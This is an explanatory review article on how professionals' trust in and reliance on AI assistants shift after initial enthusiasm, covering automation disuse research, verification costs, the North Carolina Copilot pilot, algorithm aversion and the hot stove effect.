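# Disillusionment and disuse after early enthusiasm for AI assistants

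## How trust, reliance and disuse are defined and measured

AI assistants are programs, mostly built on large language models, that write code, draft documents and answer questions on request. Many professionals adopted them enthusiastically, but some later used them less or gave them up. For example, a software engineer might try a coding assistant and like what it produces, then in the third week ship a function it got subtly wrong, lose a day tracing the fault, and go back to writing her own code. This is stopping, a neutral term for any end or sharp cut in use, whether sensible or not. The example doesn't establish whether she judged well, which depends on how often the assistant is right on her kind of task, how often she is right without it, and how long she needs to tell a good output from a bad one.

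### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The terms for describing her decision come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls that predates AI assistants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms often cause it. If a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm wrongly sounds in one healthy case out of 100, operators hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and many will learn to ignore the alarm. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation.

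Calling something underuse requires a standard for the right amount of use. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the standard of a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid whenever doing so brings the largest gain or the smallest loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would give a better result. So the engineer's stopping counts as disuse only if the assistant would have improved her results.

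Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, added an account of how people come to rely on a system too much or too little. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

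Calibration can be divided further into resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If the bad function makes the engineer doubt the assistant's database code but does not change her confidence in its unit tests, her trust is functionally specific. Likewise, in experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

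An overcorrection is a fall in trust below what the tool's reliability warrants. A user has outdated distrust if she was right about an earlier version but did not revise her opinion when the tool improved. Lee and See describe a loop that makes outdated distrust likely. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they collect little new evidence that could restore their trust.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

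A person can distrust an assistant but use it often, or think well of it but not use it. In Lee and See's model, trust is one of several influences on reliance, alongside workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and users' confidence in their own skill. Someone may also intend to use a system but lack the time to set it up. Self-confidence matters particularly for professionals. In an experiment by Kantowitz and colleagues that Lee and See describe, errors in a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

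Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a split between trust and reliance in interviews with eight graduate students. The students trusted teaching staff but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They relied heavily on AI systems despite doubting their accuracy, because the systems were available at night and nobody was there to judge. Eight interviews are enough to show that this split occurs, but too few to estimate how common it is.

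Studies disagree on how closely trust and dependence are related. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Muir and Moray had reported a high positive correlation in *Trust in automation. Part II*, which described experiments with a simulated process plant. They also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. The setting may account for some of the difference, since a simulation removes many of the deadlines, habits and office rules that shape use at work. People also tend to use AI assistants by choice. For automation that people choose whether to use, according to Patton's dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a small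 body of research suggests that the decision depends on trust and self-confidence together, not on accuracy. If that holds for assistants, a person's decision to stop using one is weak evidence about how good it was.

Trust questionnaires cannot establish whether people are right to stop using an AI assistant. A user may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with her. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. Researchers must also know whether the user's trust changes with evidence and whether her actions fit the risk of the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

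### Telling disuse from good judgment

Suppose the engineer faces 100 tasks. The assistant gets 80 right. She would get 70 right working alone, and her chance of success on a task doesn't depend on whether the assistant gets it right. She looks at each output, accepts some, discards the rest, and does those tasks herself.

| | Assistant right (80 tasks) | Assistant wrong (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
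| She accepts (70 tasks) | 60 correct acceptances | 10 incorrect acceptances: misuse |
| She rejects (30 tasks) | 20 incorrect rejections: disuse | 10 correct rejections |

She gets 60 right answers from the outputs she accepts. She rejects 20 correct outputs and gets 14 of those right herself. She also rejects 10 wrong outputs and gets 7 of those right, which brings her total to 81. Accepting every output would have given her 80, so choosing among them gained her one right answer. If she stopped using the assistant, she would get 70. On these figures, and with nothing else at stake, stopping would be disuse, because she would get ten or eleven fewer right answers in every hundred.

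This verdict holds only if the assistant is also right on 80 of 100 tasks in her own work. If that figure comes from textbook exercises, and the assistant is right on only 60 of 100 tasks in her company's old and badly documented code, she does better alone. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, argues that lawyers likewise need evidence about the task at hand, because they cannot judge whether to rely on a tool from evidence about AI tools in general or from its record on other tasks.

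Experimenters measure misuse and disuse in more than one way. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the rate at which people erred when an aid was wrong, and disuse as the rate at which they erred when it was right. Their participants used an automated detector to help them look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, and erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed judged reliance by the final decision alone. These studies counted following wrong advice as over-reliance and ignoring right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person first thought. Another ten recorded people's own answers before showing them the advice, then checked whether they switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and kept their own when the AI's was wrong. This takes more work, but it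 excludes cases in which the person and the AI happened to agree.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the common rule that people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because it doesn't separate how much a person relies on the AI from how well she can tell its good advice from its bad. They define reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from hers. In the example, which has 100 tasks, she and the AI are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. The AI alone is right on 24 and she alone on 14, so her choice affects the result on 38 tasks. If she follows the AI on exactly the 24 where it alone is right, she finishes with 94 right answers. If she follows it on 24 of the 38 at random, her reliance is the same, but she finishes with about 76.

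In the random case, the type of loss depends on whether she could have seen signs of the outputs' quality. If she could, she relied on the assistant the right amount but on the wrong occasions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. If she could not, her best policy was to follow the assistant on all 38 and finish with 80. In that case, her shortfall of about four answers is a reliance loss, because she relied too little.

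### The cost of checking

The example has so far assumed that the engineer can judge outputs without spending any time on it. In practice, verification, meaning checking an output before acting on it, takes time. If it takes long enough, it can be rational to stop using the tool even when the tool is more accurate than the engineer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A simplified version of this model fits the example.

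Let each task take her 30 minutes alone, let the assistant's output arrive at once, and let her employer require her to check everything. A check takes *c* minutes and catches every error, after which she redoes the task with her usual 70% chance of success. Over 100 tasks, working alone takes 3,000 minutes and yields 70 right answers. Working with the assistant takes 100*c* minutes of checking plus 600 minutes of redoing, and yields 94. If she counts only minutes, the two come out equal at *c* = 24. Right answers have value too, so let *v* be the difference between a right and a wrong result, expressed in minutes of her time. She is indifferent when

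94*v* − 100*c* − 600 = 70*v* − 3,000, which gives *c* = 24 + 0.24*v*.

When *v* is 50 minutes, the threshold is 36 minutes. If a check takes longer than that, as it might with long and unfamiliar code, a rational user stops using the assistant, even though it is right on 80 tasks and she is right on 70.

This result depends largely on the duty to check. Without it, she could accept every output unread and get 80 right answers in no time, which is both more accurate and faster than working alone. Checking would then be worthwhile only if each check took less than a minute, because it yields 14 more right answers, worth 700 minutes, but redoing the failures uses up 600 of those minutes. Slow checking can thus lead a conscientious worker to stop using the assistant and a careless one to accept everything. A worker with no duty to check would have reason to stop only if the assistant's errors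 did her more harm than her own. In the example, each would have to set her back an extra 175 minutes, which may seem realistic to an engineer who has lost a day to a single fault.

Lawyers have the obligation the example assumes. *From Process to Evidence* lists what a lawyer may do when checking takes a lot of work: turn the task down, do it without the tool, split it and use the tool only on the parts she can check, check everything however much work it takes, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Some of these options may still expose her to liability. Working without the tool can be a sound choice.

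Huang and colleagues also show that a rational worker's behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, the benefit of delegating rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing, and a small change in skill at checking can move a worker from one to the other. Someone who drops an assistant overnight may have crossed this threshold, so the suddenness alone does not show that she overreacted. The threshold depends on the burden of checking, which is poorly known. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work users do to make AI usable, notes that most research on verification has dealt with high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that the accumulated burden of routine checking has had less attention.

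### What each kind of data can show

Most evidence about AI use does not record whether the output was right, so it is not enough to fill in the table above. In a repeated cross-section, researchers survey different people each time and learn only how the average changed. If 60% of engineers report weekly use in spring and 60% in autumn, nobody may have changed, or 15% of engineers may have stopped while another 15% started. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a panel, in which they question or observe the same people repeatedly.

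Usage logs are records that the software keeps of who opened it and which suggestions they accepted. They show the day someone stopped using the software without relying on that person's memory, but they rarely show why, and a person who moves to a rival product looks the same as one who has given up on AI. Payment records are used to calculate churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, and retention, the share who stay. A monthly churn of 5% leaves 54% of the original customers after a year. These measures are also imperfect evidence of disuse, because some customers who leave switch to a competitor and some employers keep paying for accounts that nobody opens.

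In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the assistant, or who sees it make a mistake. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the assistant or the mistake. Trials come closest to measuring disuse because they can show whether people would have done better with the tool. However, their participants are often the wrong people for the question. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and few researchers have followed how reliance develops over time.

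Some statistical effects can look like disillusionment or hide it. One is regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be closer to the average the next time they are measured. For example, a group of engineers might each open an assistant ten times a week on average, but fifteen times in busy weeks and five in quiet ones. If a researcher selects the "heavy users" from one week, their average use will soon fall by a third, even though none of them has changed their mind about the assistant. A comparison group chosen in the same way guards against this mistake.

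Attrition is the loss of participants from a study, as distinct from churn, the loss of customers from a product. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 panel members stop using AI, that half of these ignore the next questionnaire because the subject no longer concerns them, and that 90% of the continuing users reply. The researchers hear from 100 people who stopped and 720 who did not, so they estimate the rate of stopping at 12% when it is 20%. If the busiest users are the ones who don't reply, the estimate will be too high instead.

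Researchers disagree about what happens after early enthusiasm for AI assistants. Some think users who cut back have learned how useful the tools are in their own work. Others think these users overreact to errors, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, and abandon tools that would have helped them. A third group thinks few professionals have stopped using the tools, even if surveys report falling trust.

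## The case that users cut back because they have learned

A professional who cuts back on an AI assistant may have learned how useful it is to her. At first she had to judge it by publicity, colleagues' enthusiasm and demonstrations chosen because they worked. A few weeks of using it for her own tasks gave her better evidence. Suppose she found that the assistant summarised meetings well but made a mess of her spreadsheets, so she kept using it for meetings and stopped using it for spreadsheets. Her total use would fall, and her opinion of the tool might fall too. She would still get better results than before because she would no longer spend time fixing its spreadsheet errors, and her trust in it would better match how well it does each task.

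Early opinion of AI assistants rests heavily on hearsay. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 228 software engineers at Microsoft about AI coding tools. Half had never used one, so they answered from what they had heard. Demonstrations can also change opinion quickly. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) measured 71 computer science students' trust in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at the start and end of an 80-minute class. Average trust rose, although the students spent only 13 minutes on a task of their own and about half an hour watching the instructor use the tool.

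If users learn from experience, it should correct expectations that were too low as well as those that were too high, so people who expected too little of the tool should become keener. Use should fall most on tasks the tool does badly and stay fairly steady on others. Users should also be able to notice many errors without giving up the tool altogether.

### The expectation-confirmation model

Information systems researchers usually explain this process with the expectation-confirmation model. In *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, Bhattacherjee (2001) adapted the model from a theory of consumer behaviour to explain why people accept a new system and later abandon it.

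A user begins with an expectation, tries the system and compares the two. Confirmation is the degree to which the system's performance matches what she expected. The model then has five links:

1. Confirmation makes her more satisfied.
2. Confirmation also raises her estimate of how useful the system is, and disappointment lowers it.
3. The more useful she finds the system, the more satisfied she is.
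4. Satisfaction strengthens her intention to continue.
5. Perceived usefulness also strengthens that intention directly.

Bhattacherjee found support for all five links in a survey of online banking users. The model has no separate term for how well the system performs. According to *expectation confirmation theory*, a guide from Newcastle University, the model assumes that confirmation already captures the effect of performance.

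This makes it harder to use the model to show that people stop for good reasons. Suppose an assistant saves each of two colleagues 20 minutes a day, but one expected to save an hour and the other ten minutes. The model predicts that the first will be less satisfied and less inclined to continue. If she stops, she has learned that the publicity was wrong, but she also loses 20 minutes a day, so by the standard of a rational decision maker her stopping is disuse.

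Later research makes this problem look more serious. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* reports a field study of 1,113 people at two points in time, and concludes that two further ideas are needed to explain their reactions. One is that people tend to overlook a small gap between expectation and experience but exaggerate a large one. The other, from prospect theory, is that a shortfall weighs more than a gain of the same size. Inflated publicity might therefore lead even users who pay attention to the evidence to rate a tool lower than it deserves.

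Islam, Mäntymäki and Bhattacherjee (2017), in *Towards a Decomposed Expectation Confirmation Model of IT Continuance*, instead separated expectations of usefulness from expectations of usability, since a system can be easier to use but less useful than people expected. Something like this happened when a state agency tried Microsoft's office assistant.

### The North Carolina study

In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation, which has about 11,000 employees, ran an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and PowerPoint. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports two surveys of the participants, one before they had training or access and one in the last week. All 175 participants answered the first survey and 133 answered both.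 The researchers excluded nine people who gave the same answer to every question in one of the surveys. That left 124 people, 81% of whom had little or no experience of Copilot at the start.

Each questionnaire had four items on each of four subjects, which participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Before | After | Change | Effect size (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
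| Perceived usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Perceived ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 | 0.21 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 | 0.16 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 | 0.11 |

Researchers usually call an *r* of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Only the fall in usefulness was statistically significant, and it was mild, at about a third of a standard deviation. The average rating remained well above the neutral point of 3, and participants were, if anything, slightly more inclined to use Copilot than before.

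Individuals' answers changed much more than the averages did. Shoghli and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort participants by their first answers into 35 "Skeptics", 70 "Cautiously Positive" users and 19 "Champions". They then assigned each person's later answers to the original group they most resembled. Thirteen of the 19 Champions (68%) moved down, eleven to Cautiously Positive and two to Skeptics. Fourteen of the 35 Skeptics (40%) moved up. The eleven Champions who became Cautiously Positive lowered their ratings of usefulness by 0.89 points and of trust by 0.64. The Skeptics who moved up raised their ratings of trust by 0.61 points and of intention to use Copilot by 0.95.

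The researchers also asked people which tasks they expected to use Copilot for and, later, which they had used it for. They reported the answers separately for the 21 people who moved to a less favourable group and the 103 who did not.

| | Others: expected | Others: used | Moved down: expected | Moved down: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 86% | 93% | 100% | 86% |
| Communication | 83% | 84% | 86% | 71% |
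| Finding information | 68% | 65% | 76% | 62% |
| Brainstorming | 55% | 46% | 62% | 52% |
| Data and charts | 71% | 44% | 86% | 38% |
| Presentations | 62% | 34% | 62% | 33% |

Most participants thus kept Copilot for summaries and messages, and far fewer than expected used it for charts and slides. The falls for data and charts were significant in both groups, and the fall for presentations was significant in the larger one. Written comments give a plausible reason. One participant complained that "the functionality in Excel is lacking". There is separate evidence that a similar tool helps with email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 6,000 workers in which those who used the tool spent three fewer hours a week on email.

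This is the best available evidence for selective use, but it has other possible explanations. The agency encouraged staff to use Copilot for internal messages and for summaries of non-sensitive material, so they may have kept using it for these tasks partly because their employer approved. Approval cannot be the whole explanation, because the weekly training also covered presentations, where use fell far short of expectations. The figures also don't show how many people tried a task and then gave it up, because the first figure in each pair counts tasks that people expected to do with Copilot, and some may never have tried them.

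The answers don't suggest that errors were the main cause of the disappointment, either. The share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46% among the 103, and from 67% to 33% among the 21 who moved down, although the second fall was not significant. Worry about jobs and skills rose in both groups, and among the 21 it rose from one person (5%) to ten (48%). Some people may have lost enthusiasm for Copilot because of what it could mean for their own work, however well it performed.

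### How much of the movement was real

Some users would have moved between groups even if nobody had changed their mind. Champions could only move down and Skeptics could only move up, and because of regression to the mean, people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give more moderate ones in the next. When this is the cause, other people's answers become more extreme, so the overall spread stays about the same. In North Carolina, 13 Champions left their group and nine Cautiously Positive users joined it. The standard deviation went from 0.71 to 0.73 for usefulness scores and from 0.77 to 0.74 for trust. Opinions were about as far apart at the end as at the start, although Shoghli and colleagues describe a convergence on the middle group. Users may still have learned from experience, if differences in how well Copilot suited their jobs replaced differences in how much they had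 believed the publicity.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. Champions' ratings of usefulness fell by 0.80 points, from 4.75 to 3.95, and the general fall accounts for 0.23 of this. Skeptics stayed at 3.05 while the average dropped, so their distance from it shrank by 29%, from 0.80 to 0.57. If regression to the mean caused all of that shrinkage and pulled Champions in by the same proportion, it would account for another 0.26 points of their fall. That would leave 0.31 points of disappointment specific to Champions, and part of that could be chance because the group had only 19 people. The 68% figure therefore exaggerates how many enthusiasts became disillusioned.

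Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the general fall in usefulness ratings, because the first survey included everyone in the pilot. It might still have contributed if staff had joined when they were unusually keen. Their intention to use Copilot should then have fallen too, but it rose slightly.

The wording of the questions may also explain the fall in the usefulness score. Before the pilot, participants said whether Copilot "will help me accomplish tasks more quickly". Afterwards, the researchers reworded the items to ask about experience. People can easily agree that a new tool will help, but they may need to remember an occasion before saying that it did. The new wording could therefore have lowered the score even if no one was disappointed. Still, the researchers reworded all four sets of questions, and only usefulness fell. People who think users cut back because they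 have learned would also want to compare forecasts with experience, as these questions do.

Attrition probably matters less. The 42 people who skipped the second survey had started with slightly higher ratings of usefulness than those who stayed (3.97 against 3.82), but the difference was not significant. Their ratings would have had to rise by about 0.7 points to erase the average fall, and even the Skeptics who moved up raised theirs by only 0.41. If the people who didn't reply were the ones who had lost interest, the true fall was larger.

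The lack of a control group is harder to address. In the Microsoft study, which had one, engineers who went without the tool for three weeks still became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills. Their average rating rose by 0.23 points, as much as the usefulness rating fell in North Carolina, so answers can evidently shift this much without the tool.

A modest fall in perceived usefulness is therefore likely but not certain. The study provides less evidence about whether people cut back, because few participants had used Copilot before the pilot, the researchers had no usage logs, and eight weeks may be too short. Butler and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about 11 weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot before they report being more productive. If so, some of the disappointed participants may have judged it too early.

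### Other studies that followed the same people

In the Microsoft study, by contrast, opinions of AI coding tools improved. Butler and colleagues randomly chose which of a group of engineers new to GitHub Copilot would get it for three weeks. Among the 35 in the final sample who received it, agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

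The learning view can fit both results. The Microsoft engineers began sceptical and became keener, while the North Carolina staff began with high hopes and lowered them. The two groups finished close together, at 3.51 and 3.62, but this may be a coincidence because they used different tools and answered different questions. The Microsoft result is also weaker than one would expect from a trial, because the reported rises compare the engineers with their own earlier answers, not with the control group. The researchers also excluded the people least attracted to the tool, the quarter of those given Copilot who said they never used it.

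The engineers' daily diaries show in more detail how people choose tasks. One engineer was delighted by how well Copilot wrote documentation. Another, who was editing configuration files, found that it "gets more wrong than right". We would expect such distinctions if users were learning which tasks the tool does well. But some engineers said that AI could not help with debugging, while others were using it for just that. Some first complained that the tool was no help with a task and later discovered how to use it for that task. People who narrow their use early may therefore be responding to what they have yet to learn about a tool, as well as to its limits.

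Students can also become more trusting while they learn about a tool's faults. After their class, the 71 students in the study by Shah and colleagues spent ten days using Copilot to help add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. Their average trust was higher after the project than at the start. Incorrect suggestions were a common reason students gave for trusting Copilot less, and after the project most students stressed that a competent programmer had to check or correct its work. However, the coursework required Copilot, so they were not free to stop using it.

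A study at a German technical institute suggests that selective use can develop while total use grows. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, 74% said they used AI for difficult problems, compared with 57% for simple ones and 48% for complex ones. Participants seem to have had good reason to be selective about complex problems, since they got only 48% of answers right on the most complex of four test problems. But their belief that they had the right answer to that problem exceeded their actual success by almost 35 percentage points. People who misjudge their results this badly will find it hard to learn from them which tasks a tool does well.

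The rise in daily use is uncertain because the three surveys were small (21, 36 and 23 respondents) and some people joined late or dropped out. The surveys therefore resemble a repeated cross-section more than a strict panel.

The closest match to the pattern the learning view describes comes from a group of knowledge workers. In *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (2024), Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues had 21 young professionals keep a two-week diary of how ChatGPT affected their sense of productivity and accomplishment. Kobiella, Mitrevska and colleagues returned to participants a year later for *When efficiency meets fulfillment* (2025). According to Suh, Hadley and Saha's summary in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), these workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively. Their choices depended on control and fulfilment as well as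 efficiency. Someone may write her own reports because she enjoys it, even if ChatGPT would be faster. Her choice reflects something she has learned about her work, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT writes badly.

Long experience does not always lead users to cut back, either. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts readily pointed out its flaws but came to trust it more over time. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust by making the system harder to understand and control. This is a problem for the learning view when a tool changes often, as AI assistants do, because what a user has learned may no longer be true a few months later.

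The logistics experts also overrode correct decisions by the system to protect their colleagues' well-being. An experiment that measured only whether they followed correct advice would count this as disuse, even though the experts cared about something that the system's definition of a correct plan left out. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, concludes from the study that long-term trust depends on transparency, consistency and professionals' interpersonal values as well as performance. The planning system is a specialised tool, and the experts had kept working with it, so their experience may differ from that of people who are free to stop using a chatbot.

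### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against the learning view would be people who are let down by a tool on one task and also stop using it for tasks it does well. Such distrust would lack functional specificity. For example, an engineer who gets faulty code from an assistant might stop letting it summarise her meetings, which it had always done accurately.

The North Carolina data offer a hint of this. Among the 21 people who moved to a less favourable group, fewer used Copilot than had expected to in all six task categories, including those for which other participants kept using it. All 21 had expected to use it for summaries, and 18 did. For communication, 18 had expected to use it and 15 did. Neither difference is statistically significant. These people may also have had jobs with little to summarise, or technical documents that Copilot summarised badly.

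To find out whether users cut back because they have learned, researchers would need to record what people used an assistant for before and after it failed them, and check the quality of its work on the tasks they dropped. They would also need to follow people who stopped using it, which studies of current users cannot do. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed 95 professional engineers for six months, but only people who were using AI coding assistants at the time could complete either questionnaire. Engineers who had stopped by the second one could not explain which tasks they had taken back, or why.

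## The case that users overreact to errors

A second view holds that many people who stopped using AI assistants gave up a tool that would have helped them. On this view, people judge a machine's error more harshly than the same error by themselves or a colleague. They then stop using the machine, so they no longer see the evidence that would correct their judgment. An engineer might forgive a colleague for a bug but give up her AI assistant over a similar one, and still judge the assistant by that failure a year later.

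Psychologists have run laboratory studies of how people react to automation errors since at least the early 1990s. Even if users judged every error fairly, some would still be wrong about a tool because, by chance, they would lack later evidence.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published two founding studies in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

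*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee used a time series model to analyse how much people used the three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence, tracked from trial to trial, and each person's general bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. Lee and Moray concluded in their 1994 paper that people generally use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise work by hand.

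An error lowers a user's trust in the tool, and if she caught the error herself, it may also raise her confidence in her own skill. Either change can lead her to stop using the tool. Professionals who start out confident in their skill need only a small drop in trust before they prefer to work without it.

The plant experiments are better evidence that errors lower trust than that errors make people stop using automation. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But as Dzindolet and colleagues point out, Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure, and their trust changed more readily than their behaviour. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure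 with undergraduates and got different results. Muir and Moray had found that trust rests at first on faith in the machine, but in the replication faith was not the best predictor of trust, and participants used automatic control more than manual control.

### Ignoring a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues found stronger evidence of disuse when they asked participants to spot a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. An automated detector gave its answer only after participants had recorded their own. The researchers then told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. Participants chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen photographs, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among those who learned that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their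 own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

The order of the answers mattered, and misuse was more common than disuse when the detector answered first. AI assistants usually answer first, so these experiments suggest that people will accept too much of an assistant's work while they are using it. Deciding whether to keep an assistant is more like the coupon choice, because the user compares the tool's record with her own. Most people favoured themselves in the coupon choice.

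A participant who would have got eight of the ten photographs right, when the detector would have got nine, lost only 50 cents by choosing herself. Some people may have been willing to pay that to rely on their own judgment. When the researchers asked for reasons, 23% of participants in one experiment wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves, so distrust was only one motive.

Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe (2002) compared automated aids with human ones in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. The researchers explained this with a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines work flawlessly. Someone who holds it already expects colleagues to make mistakes, but a machine's mistake contradicts that belief. The same belief would make her enthusiastic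 at first, so it could explain both the early uptake of AI assistants and the later disappointment.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments, in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), tested whether people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if a human forecaster makes bigger ones.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They had to predict how real applicants had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and learned the correct answers, another saw the model's predictions and the answers, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage.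 Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own predictions. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

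Confidence ratings showed the same asymmetry. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen nothing rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only its predictions. People who had seen nothing rated their confidence in their own predictions at 2.70, compared with 2.47 among those who had seen only their own predictions, but this difference was not significant.

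Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task in which the model had a much larger advantage. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's. As before, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in the larger of two such studies, which had 1,036 participants. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. The effect appeared there too, so it does not depend on people's attachment to their own work. Comparing the studies suggests, however, that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was someone else's predictions rather than their own.

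The size of the effect varied. The published test statistics imply a correlation between seeing both forecasters perform and betting against the model of about 0.38 in the admissions study and about 0.15 in the large airline study. The tasks differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if people, though they overreacted to errors, took some account of how much better the model was.

### The hot stove effect

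A harsh first judgment would do little lasting harm if people kept testing the tool. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explained why they often don't. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stops choosing it and never finds out. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain behaviour that others attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

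For example, suppose an engineer gets 55% of a certain kind of task right on her own, and checking costs her nothing. A good assistant succeeds on 70% of these tasks and a bad one on 40%. She tries an assistant three times and stops if it fails at least twice. The chance that she gives up a good assistant is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%.

The same rule has a 65% chance of making her give up a bad assistant. Suppose everyone still using an assistant tries it 20 more times, then stops if it has succeeded ten times or fewer. If 1,000 people start with each assistant, the expected results are as follows.

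| | Good assistant (70%) | Bad assistant (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after three tries | 216 | 648 |
| Stop after 20 more tries | 38 | 307 |
| Still using it | 746 | 45 |

After three tries, 352 people in this example are wrongly still using the bad assistant, and 216 have wrongly given up the good one. After 20 more tries, the first number has fallen to 45 and the second has risen to 254. This happens without anyone being prejudiced against machines, because people who quit after three tries learn nothing more about the assistant they left.

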